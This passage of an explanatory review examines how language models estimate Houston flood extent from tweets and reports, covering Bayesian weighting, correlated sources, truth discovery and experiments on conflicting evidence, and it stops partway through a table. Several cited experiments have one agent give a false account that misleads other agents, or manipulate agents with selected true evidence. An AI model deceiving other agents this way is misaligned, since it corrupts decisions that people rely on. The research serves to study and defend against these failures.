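The final number also has an arithmetic problem. With the published weights, the highest result that the system can get from 35% and 60% is 42.5%, which corresponds to a weight of 70% on text and 30% on images:

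0.7 × 35 + 0.3 × 60 = 42.5

The images would need a weight of about 40% for the estimate to reach 45.1%. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even unrounded inputs of 35.5% and 60.5% would give only 43%. Either the system used other weights or another step changed the number, yet Xiao and colleagues write that the weights operated "as designed". An estimate of 42.5% would still have been very good, less than 3 points from the map. But the exact match is weak evidence for the published method if that method does not produce it.

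### New failures

The revised error analysis has new categories and new examples. In ZIP code 77026, the system anchored on reports of road closures and estimated a flood extent of 35%, but the map shows 72.3%. A closed road is good evidence of water at one point or along one route, but it doesn't show how far the water spread into nearby streets.

Road closures also contributed to the estimate for ZIP code 77020, the revision's other success, though the number was very different. Gemini 3 Flash noted that an interstate was closed at several junctions, and also relied on tweets about salvaging and cleaning up and on 311 calls about medical evacuation and storm damage. The system estimated 70%, against 70.4% on the map. The clean-up tweets were probably the better evidence, since they suggest that water entered buildings. But nothing in the reports supports 70% over 50% or 90%.

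The system overestimated ZIP code 77056, giving 70% where the map shows 37.7%, because of vivid reports about landmarks. People photograph and discuss a flooded landmark much more than a flooded side street, so a few landmarks can dominate the posts about a district. This mistake is close to regional over-generalisation, but the model extends the impact at a few prominent sites to the whole ZIP code, rather than applying news about a whole region to it.

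These misses, of 37 and 32 points, are smaller than the two in the first version. But the researchers chose which examples to print, so the change doesn't show that large errors became rarer or that the original errors disappeared. The revised paper still warns of "susceptibility to contrarian reports and regional over-generalization" and attributes the finding to its error analysis, though it no longer includes the two cases that illustrated it.

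### Errors that cluster on the map

The revision also examines whether neighbouring ZIP codes have similar errors, using a statistic called Moran's I. *Chapter 13 Spatial Autocorrelation* explains that Moran's I is the slope of the best-fitting line when each area's value is plotted against the average value in the areas around it, with both on a common scale. A value near zero means that the error in one area reveals little about the errors in neighbouring areas.

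Xiao and colleagues report 0.175 for flood extent and 0.391 for damage. With the usual way of averaging neighbours, if the damage error in one ZIP code is 10 points above average, the errors around it tend to be about 4 points above average. For flood extent, they tend to be a little under 2 points above.

Because some clustering can arise by chance, analysts shuffle the values among the areas many times and see how often the shuffled map is as clustered as the real one. *Chapter 13 Spatial Autocorrelation* finds a Moran's I of 0.28 for incomes in the counties of Maine, and only three of 199 shuffles gave a more extreme value. How much Moran's I varies across shuffled maps depends on the number of areas and on which areas count as neighbours. For 77 districts of Chicago, *13.5 Moran’s I* gives a standard deviation of about 0.07, and the standard deviation is usually smaller with more areas.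 Both Houston values are therefore probably higher than chance alone would produce, though the evidence is clearer for damage.

The two values may not be directly comparable. According to *13.5 Moran's I*, comparing two variables is valid only if the analyst uses the same neighbours and weights for both. The researchers could check damage in fewer ZIP codes than they could check flood extent, so some areas may have had different neighbours in the two calculations.

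Moran's I also can't show where the errors cluster or why. Regional over-generalisation could cause this clustering, because the system can use the same regional tweets for several neighbouring ZIP codes and misjudge them all in the same direction. Shared rain gauges, errors in the official records and a lack of reports from the edges of the city could also cause it. Clustered errors are harder for responders to catch. If the estimate for one ZIP code is too low, its neighbours' estimates are likely to be too low as well, so comparing them may offer false reassurance.

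## How much one report or a few places should count

Probability theory can estimate how much weight a report deserves, and so whether a model gave it too much, if the analyst states some assumptions. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, a resident's "it's dry here" should lower the estimate for a whole ZIP code by less than ten percentage points. In ZIP code 77061, one such tweet lowered the system's estimate almost to zero.

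### What one dry report is worth

Bayesian updating is a rule for changing a belief when evidence arrives. The analyst starts with a degree of belief in each of several possibilities and estimates how likely the new report would be under each. The analyst then raises the belief in possibilities that made the report likely and lowers it in the rest. A "dry" report is very likely in a ZIP code that is 10% under water, but it is still quite likely in one that is 50% under water, so it is only weak evidence that the flooding is 10% rather than 50%.

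The following example is illustrative, and its numbers do not come from Houston. Before reading any local reports, an analyst thinks that about 40% of a ZIP code is under water but is far from sure. The curve that statisticians call Beta(2,3) expresses this. Its mean is 40%, and it puts the chance that the true share lies between 10% and 75% at about nine in ten. Its two numbers behave like counts of earlier reports, two wet and three dry, so updating is just addition:

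estimate = (2 + wet reports)/(5 + all reports)

One dry report from a randomly chosen spot lowers the estimate to 2/6, or 33%. It leaves the analyst nearly as unsure as before, since the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the mean, only shrinks from 20 percentage points to 18. Ten independent dry reports lower the estimate to 2/15, or 13%. To reach the 0.5% that the system gave for 77061, the analyst would need about 395 dry reports and no wet ones, since 2/400 is 0.5%.

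A weaker starting belief would move further, but for a single dry report to take the estimate from 40% to 0.5%, the starting belief could carry only about an eightieth of the report's weight. A Beta curve that weak puts nearly all the probability at the two ends, which amounts to assuming that each ZIP code is either almost entirely under water or almost entirely dry. One resident's report could then settle the question. The estimate for 77061 makes sense only under that assumption, and the federal map's values for the study's own examples show that it did not hold in Houston.

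Even the drop to 33% is probably too large for a real tweet, because residents usually describe their homes, and homes flood less often than the land around them. If homes flood a quarter as often, a random resident's home would be dry 97.5% of the time in a ZIP code that is 10% under water, and 85% of the time in one that is 60% under water. For a random spot of land, the figures are 90% and 40%. A report of a dry home is therefore weak evidence about how much of the ZIP code is flooded, because it is almost equally likely in both cases.

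Residents also choose whether to report, so their reports aren't a random sample. Treating the eight wet reports and one dry report from Millbrook, the invented district, as random gives an estimate of (2 + 8)/(5 + 9), or 71%, and leaving out the dry report gives 77%. Both figures are probably too high, because people with water in the house have more reason to call than people without it. But the dry report lowers the estimate by only about 6 points, whereas the system's estimate in that example fell to 2%.

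### Ten reports that count as two

The figure of 13% after ten dry reports depends on the reports being independent. Crisis reports often aren't, because people copy each other's news and neighbours see the same water.

*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) distinguishes several ways in which reports can depend on each other. Sources may share the same evidence, confer, or have a common background that makes them reliable or unreliable together. All three can produce the same pattern of agreement, but they justify different degrees of belief.

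Pilditch and colleagues' main example is a thunderstorm. Someone who thinks a storm tomorrow is 50% likely raises that to 68% when a friend says it is coming. If a second friend agrees, and the two relied on separate weather reports that are each correct 80% of the time, belief should rise to 82%. If both used the same report, it should rise only to 76%, which makes the second friend worth a little over half as much as an independent one. More friends repeating that report can never push belief past 80%, because the report is right only 80% of the time. Ten friends with ten separate reports would push it above 99.9%. Pilditch and colleagues cite experiments in which people failed to appreciate this redundancy.

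For numerical estimates there is a simple formula. Averaging independent reports reduces the random error, and averaging correlated ones reduces it less. If every pair of n reports has a correlation of ρ (0 for unrelated reports, 1 for reports that always match), they are worth this many independent reports:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Using 1.8 in place of 10 in the earlier example leaves the estimate near 29% instead of 13%. This is an approximation, since the formula concerns averages and not Beta curves, but it gives the right order of magnitude. Other correlations give these results:

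| Correlation between reports | Ten reports count as | Estimate after 10 dry reports | Estimate after 100 dry reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 13% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 19% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 29% | 29% |
| 1 | 1 | 33% | 33% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the last ninety reports add almost nothing. The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case, however many reports arrive. Even with an unlimited supply of dry reports, the correlation would have to be below about 0.0025 to bring the estimate down to 0.5%. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) finds the same kind of ceiling for sources with correlated errors and describes the upper bounds on precision as "remarkably low".

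A contrary report can also count for more when the reports it contradicts share a source. If Millbrook's eight callers were all repeating one broadcast, they would count as one wet report against one dry one, and the estimate would fall from 71% to 3/7, or 43%.

Nobody can determine ρ from a list of tweets, and the problem gets worse when reports pass through other people. Pilditch and colleagues add a third friend, Danny, who has spoken to the first two and passes on only a conclusion. Whether the first two had separate evidence still matters, but Danny's report doesn't reveal it. The researchers show that a Bayesian network, the standard diagram for such calculations, can't work out how much Danny's report should count, so the analyst has to supply the number the network was supposed to calculate. A relief worker faces the same problem with a news post reading "residents report flooding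 across the north side".

### From a street to a ZIP code

A report can be strong evidence about one place but weak evidence about the larger area around it. Suppose the analyst gives a street a 40% chance of being flooded, and a resident who is right 95% of the time says it is dry. The chance of flooding there drops to about 3%. For the surrounding ZIP code, the same report lowers the expected flood extent only from 40% to 33%, and by less if the resident was describing just a home. The system mistakenly ignored this difference in 77061.

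The reverse mistake, the ecological fallacy, is drawing a conclusion about one member of a group from a figure for the whole group. If 40% of a region is flooded, every ZIP code could be 40% under water, or half could be 80% under water and the other half dry, in which case 40% is wrong for all of them. An analyst therefore needs to know how much flooding varies within the region as well as the average.

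Boundaries complicate both inferences. Two square kilometres of floodwater cover half of a four-square-kilometre district, but only a tenth of a twenty-square-kilometre one. ZIP codes are designed for mail delivery, so one may include both a riverside street and a hill that never floods. A report that "the whole neighbourhood is under water" can therefore be accurate when almost any percentage of the ZIP code is flooded.

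### One weight, two opposite mistakes

Statisticians have a standard method for combining a few local observations with knowledge of the wider region. A tutorial from Stan, a software project for Bayesian statistics, compares it with the two extremes. Complete pooling assumes that every place is the same, and no pooling assumes that places are unrelated. Partial pooling lies between them and estimates from the data how similar the places are. For a flooded ZIP code it amounts to a weighted average:

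estimate = w × local share + (1 − w) × regional share

The local share is the fraction of local reports that are wet. The weight w grows with the number of local reports, so the estimate relies more on the region when there are few of them. The earlier example used partial pooling with w = n/(n + 5), where n is the number of independent reports. One dry report gets a weight of 1/6, which gives 1/6 × 0% + 5/6 × 40%, or 33%. Ten reports would get a weight of 2/3.

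The 5 in that formula corresponds to a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in flood extent across the region's ZIP codes. If the standard deviation were only 5 points, one dry report should lower the estimate from 40% to 39.6%. If it were 40 points, as it might be where levees protect some districts completely, the same report should lower the estimate to about 13%. A developer could estimate the standard deviation from maps of past floods.

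The U.S. Census Bureau uses the same logic to estimate child poverty by county. Its *2010 - 2024 County-Level Estimation Details* explains how it combines each county's survey result with a prediction from a statistical model. The weight on the prediction is the survey's sampling variance divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to the model's imperfect fit. The estimate for a county with few respondents is therefore based mostly on the prediction. In the flood example, this rule puts a weight of 0.20/(0.20 + 0.04), or 5/6, on the regional figure after one report, the same as before. *Multilevel Models Allow Modular Specification of What and Where to Regularize* (2018) describes the goal as letting a local estimate "have authority (when precise)" and otherwise deferring to the model.

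The contrary-report error comes from setting w far too high. If the regional figure was 40%, an estimate of 0.5% implies a weight of almost 99% on one resident's report, compared with 17% in the example. Regional over-generalisation comes from setting w too low. Suppose ten randomly placed residents of Hillside, the invented suburb on high ground, now report, and only one has water. With a regional figure of 70%, partial pooling gives 2/3 × 10% + 1/3 × 70%, or 30%. A system that still answers 70% gives the ten reports no weight.

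ZIP code 77494 fits this scheme less neatly. Since Xiao and colleagues print no local tweets for it, a low weight on local text was correct, and the main problem was the regional figure. Partial pooling requires a measured average for the region, and a handful of dramatic posts about Houston and Bellaire doesn't provide one. The system also gave 75% without a range. With no local reports, the Beta(2,3) analyst would have estimated 40%, with a plausible range of 10% to 75%.

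### Learning which sources to trust

So far every report has had the same reliability. Truth discovery is a family of methods that drop this assumption and estimate which claims are true and which sources are reliable at the same time. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, describe the usual procedure. The method gives every source an equal weight, takes a weighted vote on each question, and then raises the weight of sources that agreed with the winning answers and lowers the others. It repeats these steps until the answers or the weights stop changing. Some versions express the goal as a single sum to minimise:

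total disagreement = sum of (source weight × distance between the source's claim and the accepted answer)

Truth discovery is attractive because a reliable minority can outweigh the majority. In the survey's example, three sources give birthplaces for six politicians. Two put Barack Obama's birth in Kenya and one in Hawaii, so a majority vote gets it wrong, while truth discovery gives Hawaii. However, the survey reports the answers without the source weights, and the correct result isn't automatic. Leaving aside Gandhi, on whom all three sources disagree, the source that was right about Obama and one of those that were wrong each match the majority on four of the other five politicians. A method that starts from a simple majority would at first rate those two sources equally, and it would need further information or a different rule to prefer Hawaii.

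Starting from equal weights can also lead the method to reject a correct minority. If four accounts repeat a mistaken broadcast that three bridges are open, and one driver correctly reports that all three are closed, the first vote is four to one for "open" on every bridge. The method then scores the driver as wrong on all three, cuts the driver's weight, and reaches the same answers with more confidence in the next round. Li and colleagues acknowledge that uniform starting weights make the results depend on the majority. They cite a task in which only one or two of 18 systems produced 62% of the true responses. Researchers have tried to set better starting weights using a small set of verified answers or a trusted outside source. In a flood, gauges or crews on the scene could supply this information.

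Many truth discovery methods rest on assumptions that disaster reports violate:

- **A source is equally reliable about everything.** A resident may be an excellent witness to one street and merely repeat rumours about the rest of the city. Some methods handle this by giving a source several reliability scores.
- **Sources do not copy each other.** Some methods look for copying by searching for shared mistakes, but this fails when people copy from a source that was right. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014), a comparison of 12 methods, includes an example in which only one of four sources is always correct. Copying among the others can lead some methods to guess or to choose wrongly.
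- **Each question has one true answer.** "Dry" and "flooded" can both be true of a ZIP code, on different streets or at different hours. Some methods even count a claim as a vote against every alternative, so a truthful report of a dry street would count against flooding elsewhere.

According to Li and colleagues, methods may misjudge the reliability of sources that make only one or two claims, and such sources can supply most of the data. A resident who posts once during a storm, for example, has no track record to judge. One method reports a confidence interval for each source's reliability, so it at least doesn't treat a single correct post as proof that the source is reliable.

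A single post can also contain several claims. The tweet from 77061, for example, denied flooding but reported a power cut. In *Beyond Truth Discovery*, Yao, Dasari and colleagues (2026) criticise existing methods for usually labelling whole posts as true or false. They used a language model to extract individual false claims from Reddit posts that earlier researchers had marked as containing false information. The 521 hurricane posts yielded 914 false claims, an average of 1.75 per post, and the 390 wildfire posts yielded 557. These figures don't show how common false claims are in disaster posts generally, because the sample included only posts already marked as containing false information.

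### When a contrary report deserves attention

All of this concerns the average for a ZIP code, but responders often need details that an average leaves out. One dry school in a flooded district barely changes the flood extent, but it may be the best place to take evacuees. If thirty people report that the roads are open and one reports that a bridge has washed out and cut off their street, the district's average hardly changes. A crew should still check the bridge, because even a 10% chance that a family is stranded can justify an hour of the crew's time.

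A witness who contradicts the other reports may also know more than the other witnesses. A resident can recognise that "the creek" in a post is a different creek, or that water collects at one junction after every storm and spreads no further. This is a reason to give a local account more weight for the places it describes, but not for the rest of the ZIP code.

A later report can outweigh many earlier ones. If twenty posts from the morning describe a dry street and one from the evening describes rising water, the evening post is the best evidence about the street that night, and averaging all 21 would hide the change. The system needs the time of each observation and the time the estimate is for.

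A single percentage hides contrary reports that have little effect on the average. A summary could give the pooled estimate and then list the contrary reports separately, with their places and times.

### Weighing evidence outside the language model

A developer can ask a language model to follow these rules, or use it only to read the reports and have a statistical model calculate how much each one should count. Franchi, Garg and colleagues (2025) took the second approach with photographs in *Bayesian Modeling of Zero-Shot Classifications for Urban Flood Detection*. Their system, BayFlood, used 926,212 dashboard camera images taken in New York City during the storm of September 29, 2023. They asked a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, whether each image showed more than a foot of standing water.

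The model flagged about 0.2% of the images. One researcher checked 500 flagged and 500 unflagged images by hand and found that 65.8% of the flagged images showed flooding, compared with 0.6% of the unflagged ones. But there were about 500 times as many unflagged images. If those rates held for all the images, roughly 1,200 flagged images and 5,500 unflagged ones showed flooding. The larger estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only three flooded images in the sample of 500, but it shows why an area without flagged images may still be flooded.

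The statistical model never sees the photographs. It receives the counts of flagged and unflagged images in each census tract (an area of about 4,000 people) and the results of the hand checks. From these it estimates how often the vision model misses floods and how often it raises false alarms. The chance that an image from a given tract gets a flag is then:

P(flag) = p × (detection rate) + (1 − p) × (false-alarm rate)

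Here p is the share of the tract's images that truly show flooding. The model estimates p from the flags, from outside data such as elevation, 311 calls and stormwater maps, and from a spatial term that penalises large differences between adjacent tracts. The spatial term partially pools each tract with its neighbours instead of with a whole region. A flag therefore has a limited effect if the surrounding tracts are dry, and a larger one if they also have flags. The median tract had 220 images, so most tracts had a reasonable amount of local evidence to weigh against the evidence from their neighbours.

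Franchi and colleagues tested BayFlood by fitting it to 30% of the images and predicting the results for the other 70%, repeating this with ten random splits. The correlation between the predicted risk and the share of flagged images in each tract was 0.57, compared with 0.39 when they used each tract's share of flagged images from the first 30% and 0.42 for a simpler method of smoothing across neighbours. Given one tract with a flooded image confirmed by hand and one without, BayFlood ranked the first higher 88% of the time, against 82% for the simpler smoothing method. Its risk estimates changed little when the researchers cut the hand-checked images to 25 flagged and 25 unflagged, which matters in a disaster, when there is little time to check thousands.

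BayFlood also found places that other sources missed. About 114,000 people lived in high-risk tracts with no flood-related 311 call, no flood sensor and no flooding predicted by the city's stormwater map. Only about 45,000 of them lived in tracts where a person had confirmed a flooded image. For the rest, the high risk is only the statistical model's estimate. The confirmed cases are a good reason not to discard a signal merely because no other source supports it.

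The method has limits that would matter in a live emergency. Classifying the images took about a week on six graphics processors. The statistical model assumes that the vision model's error rates are the same in every tract, but they clearly vary between cities. In a San Francisco storm, only 14.3% of the flagged images showed flooding. The main test used images from the same storm for fitting and prediction, so it doesn't show how well the estimates would transfer to another flood.

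Franchi and colleagues did not apply BayFlood to written posts. That would be harder because residents choose what to post, whereas cameras on moving cars record dry streets as readily as wet ones. In a version for text, the language model could extract each report's place, time and claim, and a statistical model could then estimate the flood extent. This version would need hand-checked posts to learn the error rates, a way to group reports that share a source, and some allowance for people who never report. The calculation would at least show how much weight each report had, so an analyst could see whether the estimate for an entire ZIP code depended on one tweet.

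## Experiments on how models handle conflicting reports

In most controlled experiments with conflicting documents, models tend to give the answer that more of the documents support, even if the others contain better evidence. The opposite happened in ZIP code 77061, where one resident's denial outweighed everything else the model had read. None of the experiments asked for a flood percentage, but they varied the number, order or source of conflicting reports, which Xiao and colleagues did not do with the tweets in their Houston study. Their closest test was adding an instruction that a late rain reading of 0.0 inches means the storm has passed. This reduced the error in flood extent by 1.65 percentage points, so a prompt can change how a model resolves at least one kind of conflict.

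### How many documents change an answer

Early tests usually set one document against another, as Wan, Wallace and Klein did in 2024 when they studied which evidence most influences language models' answers. A real search returns uneven groups of documents, some of which repeat each other. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) therefore collected 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. Each came with about nine paragraphs from the web, roughly half supporting each answer.

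When shown all the paragraphs, four models gave the majority answer on 68 to 73% of the questions. But the paragraphs changed a model's original answer on only 10 to 22% of the questions, which weakens the evidence that the models were following the majority. Models learn from the same web that supplied the paragraphs, so they may often have favoured the majority answer before seeing them.

In a second, more informative test, Naphade used 200 questions and gave each model up to ten documents that all contradicted its original answer. In one version the documents were all different, and in the other they were rewordings of a single document.

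| Model | Answer changed: different documents | Answer changed: one document reworded | Documents needed: different | Documents needed: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

The last two columns are averages over the questions on which the answer changed, which usually took only one or two documents. Ten rewordings of one document changed more answers than ten different documents did, even though the rewordings should count as a single report. For Llama, different documents had more influence when there were only one or two, but rewordings had more as the number grew. Crisis systems that remove only retweets are exposed to this error because they keep reworded reports.

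When Naphade began with one paragraph on each side and then added more to one side, the models changed their answers far less often, and needed more evidence to do so, than when the prompt contained no opposing paragraph. Different documents also again influenced Llama more than rewordings did, though this was not always true of the smaller models. A single report therefore has the most influence when nothing in the prompt contradicts it.

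Yes-or-no questions are a poor test of how models handle flood reports. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) used questions with several right answers. For example, a model asked when Michael Jordan was born should give 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor, and should reject a false document that gives 1998. A response counted as correct only if it included every right answer and no wrong one.

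In one experiment, all the documents were accurate and there were two correct answers, one supported by a single document and the other by up to three. As the imbalance grew, Llama 3.3 70B's score fell by up to 8%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model leaving out the answer with less support. A crisis summary could likewise omit a dry neighbourhood because fewer people posted from it.

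In another experiment, one document supported each correct answer, and the researchers added one to three documents supporting the same wrong answer. The score fell by 46%. Part of that drop is hard to blame on the model, because the researchers made the false documents by replacing the correct answer in real ones. A reader with no outside knowledge would have had little reason to reject a claim that appeared three times.

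Wang and colleagues also gave each document to a separate copy of the model, had the copies debate their answers, and used a further copy to combine them. This reduced the loss from uneven support, because a document that no other document supported still had a copy arguing for it. On the full set of 500 questions, which mixed ambiguity, false documents and irrelevant ones, the gain was small for Llama (from 32.6% to 34.4%) and larger for Qwen 2.5 72B (from 20.6% to 26.4%).

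### Order and source

A report's position in the prompt can matter as well as its content. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (September 2026) found that models relied disproportionately on the first piece of evidence, whatever it contained. The researchers compared a model's internal activity when it read all the evidence with its activity when it read each piece alone. They found the bias at every layer of the network, so it does not arise only when the model chooses its final words. Naphade measured a modest effect in Llama 3.1 70B, which was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the paragraph supporting that answer came first.

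Search systems rank the closest matches first, which may give an extra advantage to reports that resemble the question. Shuffling the reports would remove this consistent advantage, though one report would still come first in each run. If an estimate changed a lot between shuffles, that would suggest it depends on the order.

Models also respond to who made a claim. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested this in *Whose Facts Win?* on 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The researchers invented people, buildings and events so that the models could not already know the answers. Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's nationality. They attributed the tables to invented sources, presented them in both orders, and measured how much the attributions changed the probability of each answer.

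Eleven of the 13 models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media users. Repeating the less trusted source's claim could reverse this preference, even though repetition added no information. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% with extra training, while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. Because the facts were invented and equally plausible, the experiment can't show whether trusting institutions leads to more accurate answers.

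### Majorities against better-informed minorities

In some systems, several agents, each a copy of a language model with its own role and information, exchange messages before one of them decides. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether the deciding agent would follow a wrong majority.

The first experiment used a false news story. Seven agents quickly gathered popular coverage, three checked specialist sources, and a summarising agent decided whether the story was true. After five rounds, the summarising agent accepted the false story in six of ten runs, although its instructions did not tell it to follow the majority. The false story was also backed by well-known outlets and high viewing figures. There was no comparison in which the checkers outnumbered the other agents, so the effect of the majority can't be separated from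 the effect of prestige.

The second experiment did vary how many agents took each side. The agents debated how to fix a new phone that was overheating and draining its battery. Analysts, who relied on customer reviews, wanted to limit the processor's speed. Engineers, who had diagnostic logs, wanted a software patch, which was the right answer. One group always outnumbered the other seven to three, and the researchers gave the moderator an initial preference for one fix.

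The moderator abandoned the right fix by the end of all four runs in which it started with that fix and faced seven analysts, and it changed sides in three of the four runs in which it started with the wrong fix and faced seven engineers. The majority therefore swayed the moderator in both directions, which helped when the majority was right. These are rough indications, since each condition had four runs. Huang and colleagues also give percentages for the moderator's judgments during the runs, but these are harder to use because they do not fit the stated count of 16 per condition (72.5% of 16 is 11.6).

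A model deciding between answers can sometimes recognise that the minority is right if it also considers the reasons for each answer. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) tested a system that combined how often each answer appeared with a judge model's ranking of the candidates. The system recovered outnumbered right answers significantly more often than a majority vote did. In 713 sets where the right answer was in the minority, the judge's ranking scored 0.684 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Where the majority was right, however, using only the judge's first choice did worse than voting on 17.6% of the questions and better on 8.7%.

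Sometimes the minority's evidence never enters the discussion. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, created 65 tasks in which every agent received facts favouring a wrong option, while each fact pointing to the right one went to a single agent. In one task, a group has to choose an evacuation site, and the right choice is North Hill. Every agent is told that West City, across a bridge, has hotels ready with supplies, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent is told that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other agent is told that a dam upstream is about to release water.

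Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. The agents could use the scattered facts once one of them mentioned them, but often none did. Li and colleagues kept only generated tasks that GPT-4.1 could usually solve with all the facts and rarely with only its own share, so 30.1% does not estimate how often groups would choose correctly in ordinary decisions. A system like the one in Houston, where one model reads all the retrieved reports, avoids this problem unless the search misses the decisive report.

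Adding voters does not help if they all misread the same material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found that selected true reports can lead agents to an unsupported conclusion and that voting among the agents did not fix the problem.

### When one source misleads the rest

One dishonest agent can still mislead a group. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) used 120 short stories in which characters move an object from place to place. Five agents each received part of a story and had to work out together where the object ended up. The researchers ran every story twice with each of three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5), once with all the agents honest and once with a false account from an agent that had seen the final move.

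At least three of the other four agents reached the right answer in 72.5% of the honest runs, but in only 14.2% of the runs with the false account. About half of the failures in those runs ended in a majority for the wrong place, and the rest ended without agreement on a location. A second agent had also seen the final move and always reported it truthfully. By the last round, the remaining three agents endorsed the false account in 70.7% of their statements and the true one in 25.4%.

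Most of the damage came from the original statement rather than from persistent arguing. In a further test with GPT-5.5, the key witness left before the discussion. The others found the truth in 93 of 120 runs (77.5%) when the witness left without giving evidence, but in only about 31% when it gave the false account first.

In a third of the stories, the false witness invented a later move that returned the object to its previous place. These stories were the most damaging. An agent that saw the true final move could not necessarily rule out another move afterwards, and a careful human reader would also take a report of a later event seriously, so the errors were not simply a failure to count witnesses. The groups recovered best when the false witness presented an old report as a recent one.

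Yan and colleagues also added three observers with no first-hand evidence. When the observers joined the discussion, wrong majorities became 90% less common, but correct ones became less common too. The groups became more cautious but no better at finding the truth. An answer of "unknown" may be safer for an emergency manager than a confident error, but someone still has to check the place.

Describing a source as experienced can also give it decisive influence. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, five agents handled a medical case in turn. The second recommended the treatment that the clinical guidelines supported, and the third recommended a worse one. When the later agents' prompt described the third as highly experienced, the final plan was wrong in all ten runs, even though the prompt also included a reminder that authorities can be mistaken. Without that description, it was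 wrong in none of ten.

*Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these experiments to crisis work. Its disaster-response tasks divide the facts of an incident among agents that represent bodies such as emergency services, hospitals, transport authorities and local government. One agent receives misleading information, and the agents' shared notes also contain false facts. The group has to identify the misleading agent, correct the shared notes and answer a multiple-choice question.

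Across seven GPT, Gemini and Qwen models, the groups identified the misleading agent in only 13 to 19% of cases, about as often as guessing would in a group of five to eight agents. Yet they answered the question correctly in 54 to 73% of cases, compared with 71 to 93% for models given the complete, accurate facts. To explain how groups could answer correctly without identifying the misleading agent, Wan and colleagues show that many right answers did not depend on the false facts. For example, a group can be right about roads on the north side of a city while its notes still contain a false claim about the east side.

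That claim can do harm when someone asks about the east side. Wan and colleagues studied this problem in 100 medical cases where a group had answered correctly but left false facts in its notes. When they asked for a broader treatment plan from the same notes, 43% of the plans were inconsistent with plans made from accurate facts. Similarly, a crisis system that reuses its own summaries could carry errors from one district's estimate into the next.

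They also tested a procedure that compares the agents' private evidence, identifies the least supported source, and checks each shared fact against the remaining sources before anyone answers. In the disaster tasks, this raised the rate of identifying the misleading agent to 56–90% and the rate of correct answers to 58–81%. In the main test, GPT-4o wrote the false information and there was always exactly one misleading agent, whereas real posts can include any number of mistaken reports or none.

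### Why one tweet won in Houston

The results look less contradictory once the reports are sorted by what they describe. In the majority tests, every agent or document addressed the same question. In 77061, the model found nothing that contradicted the resident's denial. Naphade found that one or two documents are often enough in that situation.

A related explanation is that models follow the report whose wording best matches the question. Both the question and the tweet mentioned ZIP code 77061. Schuster and colleagues cite earlier work in which models relied more on the more relevant retrieved passages. The estimate for 77494 also fits this explanation, since the model used regional news when no report mentioned that ZIP code.

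Wording can't be the whole explanation, because other influences remain when the wording is similar. From each web page, Naphade selected the paragraph closest in meaning to the question, so all the documents were reasonably good matches, yet repetition and order still affected the answers. In Schuster and colleagues' experiments, the two tables had the same format and addressed the same fact, but the named source still shifted the result. These findings do not show what happens when one report matches the question much better than the rest.

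The Houston case can't settle this, because there was also no report contradicting the tweet, which may have come first in the prompt, as it does in the printed evidence. The model's own explanation doesn't help much either. When Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document's removal would most affect its answer, it chose correctly on only 26% of 200 questions.

Researchers could separate these explanations by rerunning 77061 with one change at a time:

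- **Wording:** replace "my zip code 77061" with the neighbourhood name "Glenbrook Valley". A much higher estimate would suggest that the matching number mattered.
- **Position:** move the denial from the start of the list to the end. A higher estimate would point to the order of the reports.
- **Opposition:** add a second resident of 77061 who reports water indoors. If the estimate rises sharply, the lack of a local contradiction was probably important.
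- **Direction:** change the denial to "It's flooded in my zip code 77061". An estimate close to 100% would show that the model treats any single local report as a description of the whole ZIP code, whether it reports water or dry ground.

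## Experiments on how a place's reputation changes damage estimates

Besides the reports in its prompt, a language model can draw on what it learned about past disasters during training, and a place name can be enough to bring that knowledge into its estimate. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, measured this with satellite images. When the request named the place in the picture, models more often reported damage to buildings that were intact.

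### Adding one sentence to the question

Chen and colleagues assembled 240 pairs of images from 43 disasters between 2011 and 2024, including Hurricane Harvey. Each pair showed the same area before the disaster, with every building intact, and afterwards, with damaged buildings. They asked 27 models that accept both images and text whether an image showed buildings damaged or destroyed by a disaster.

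The experiments used the same image and question each time and changed only the sentence before the question. One version omitted this sentence. The others named the place shown, the place of a different disaster, or a control place without a well-known disaster, such as Marseille. For one set of images, the sentence was "This is a satellite image of the port of Beirut, Lebanon", with no mention of the 2020 explosion. A false alarm is a report of damage on an image of intact buildings.

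| Place named in the request | False alarms | Real damage detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The place shown | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| A control place | 2.5% | 54.5% |

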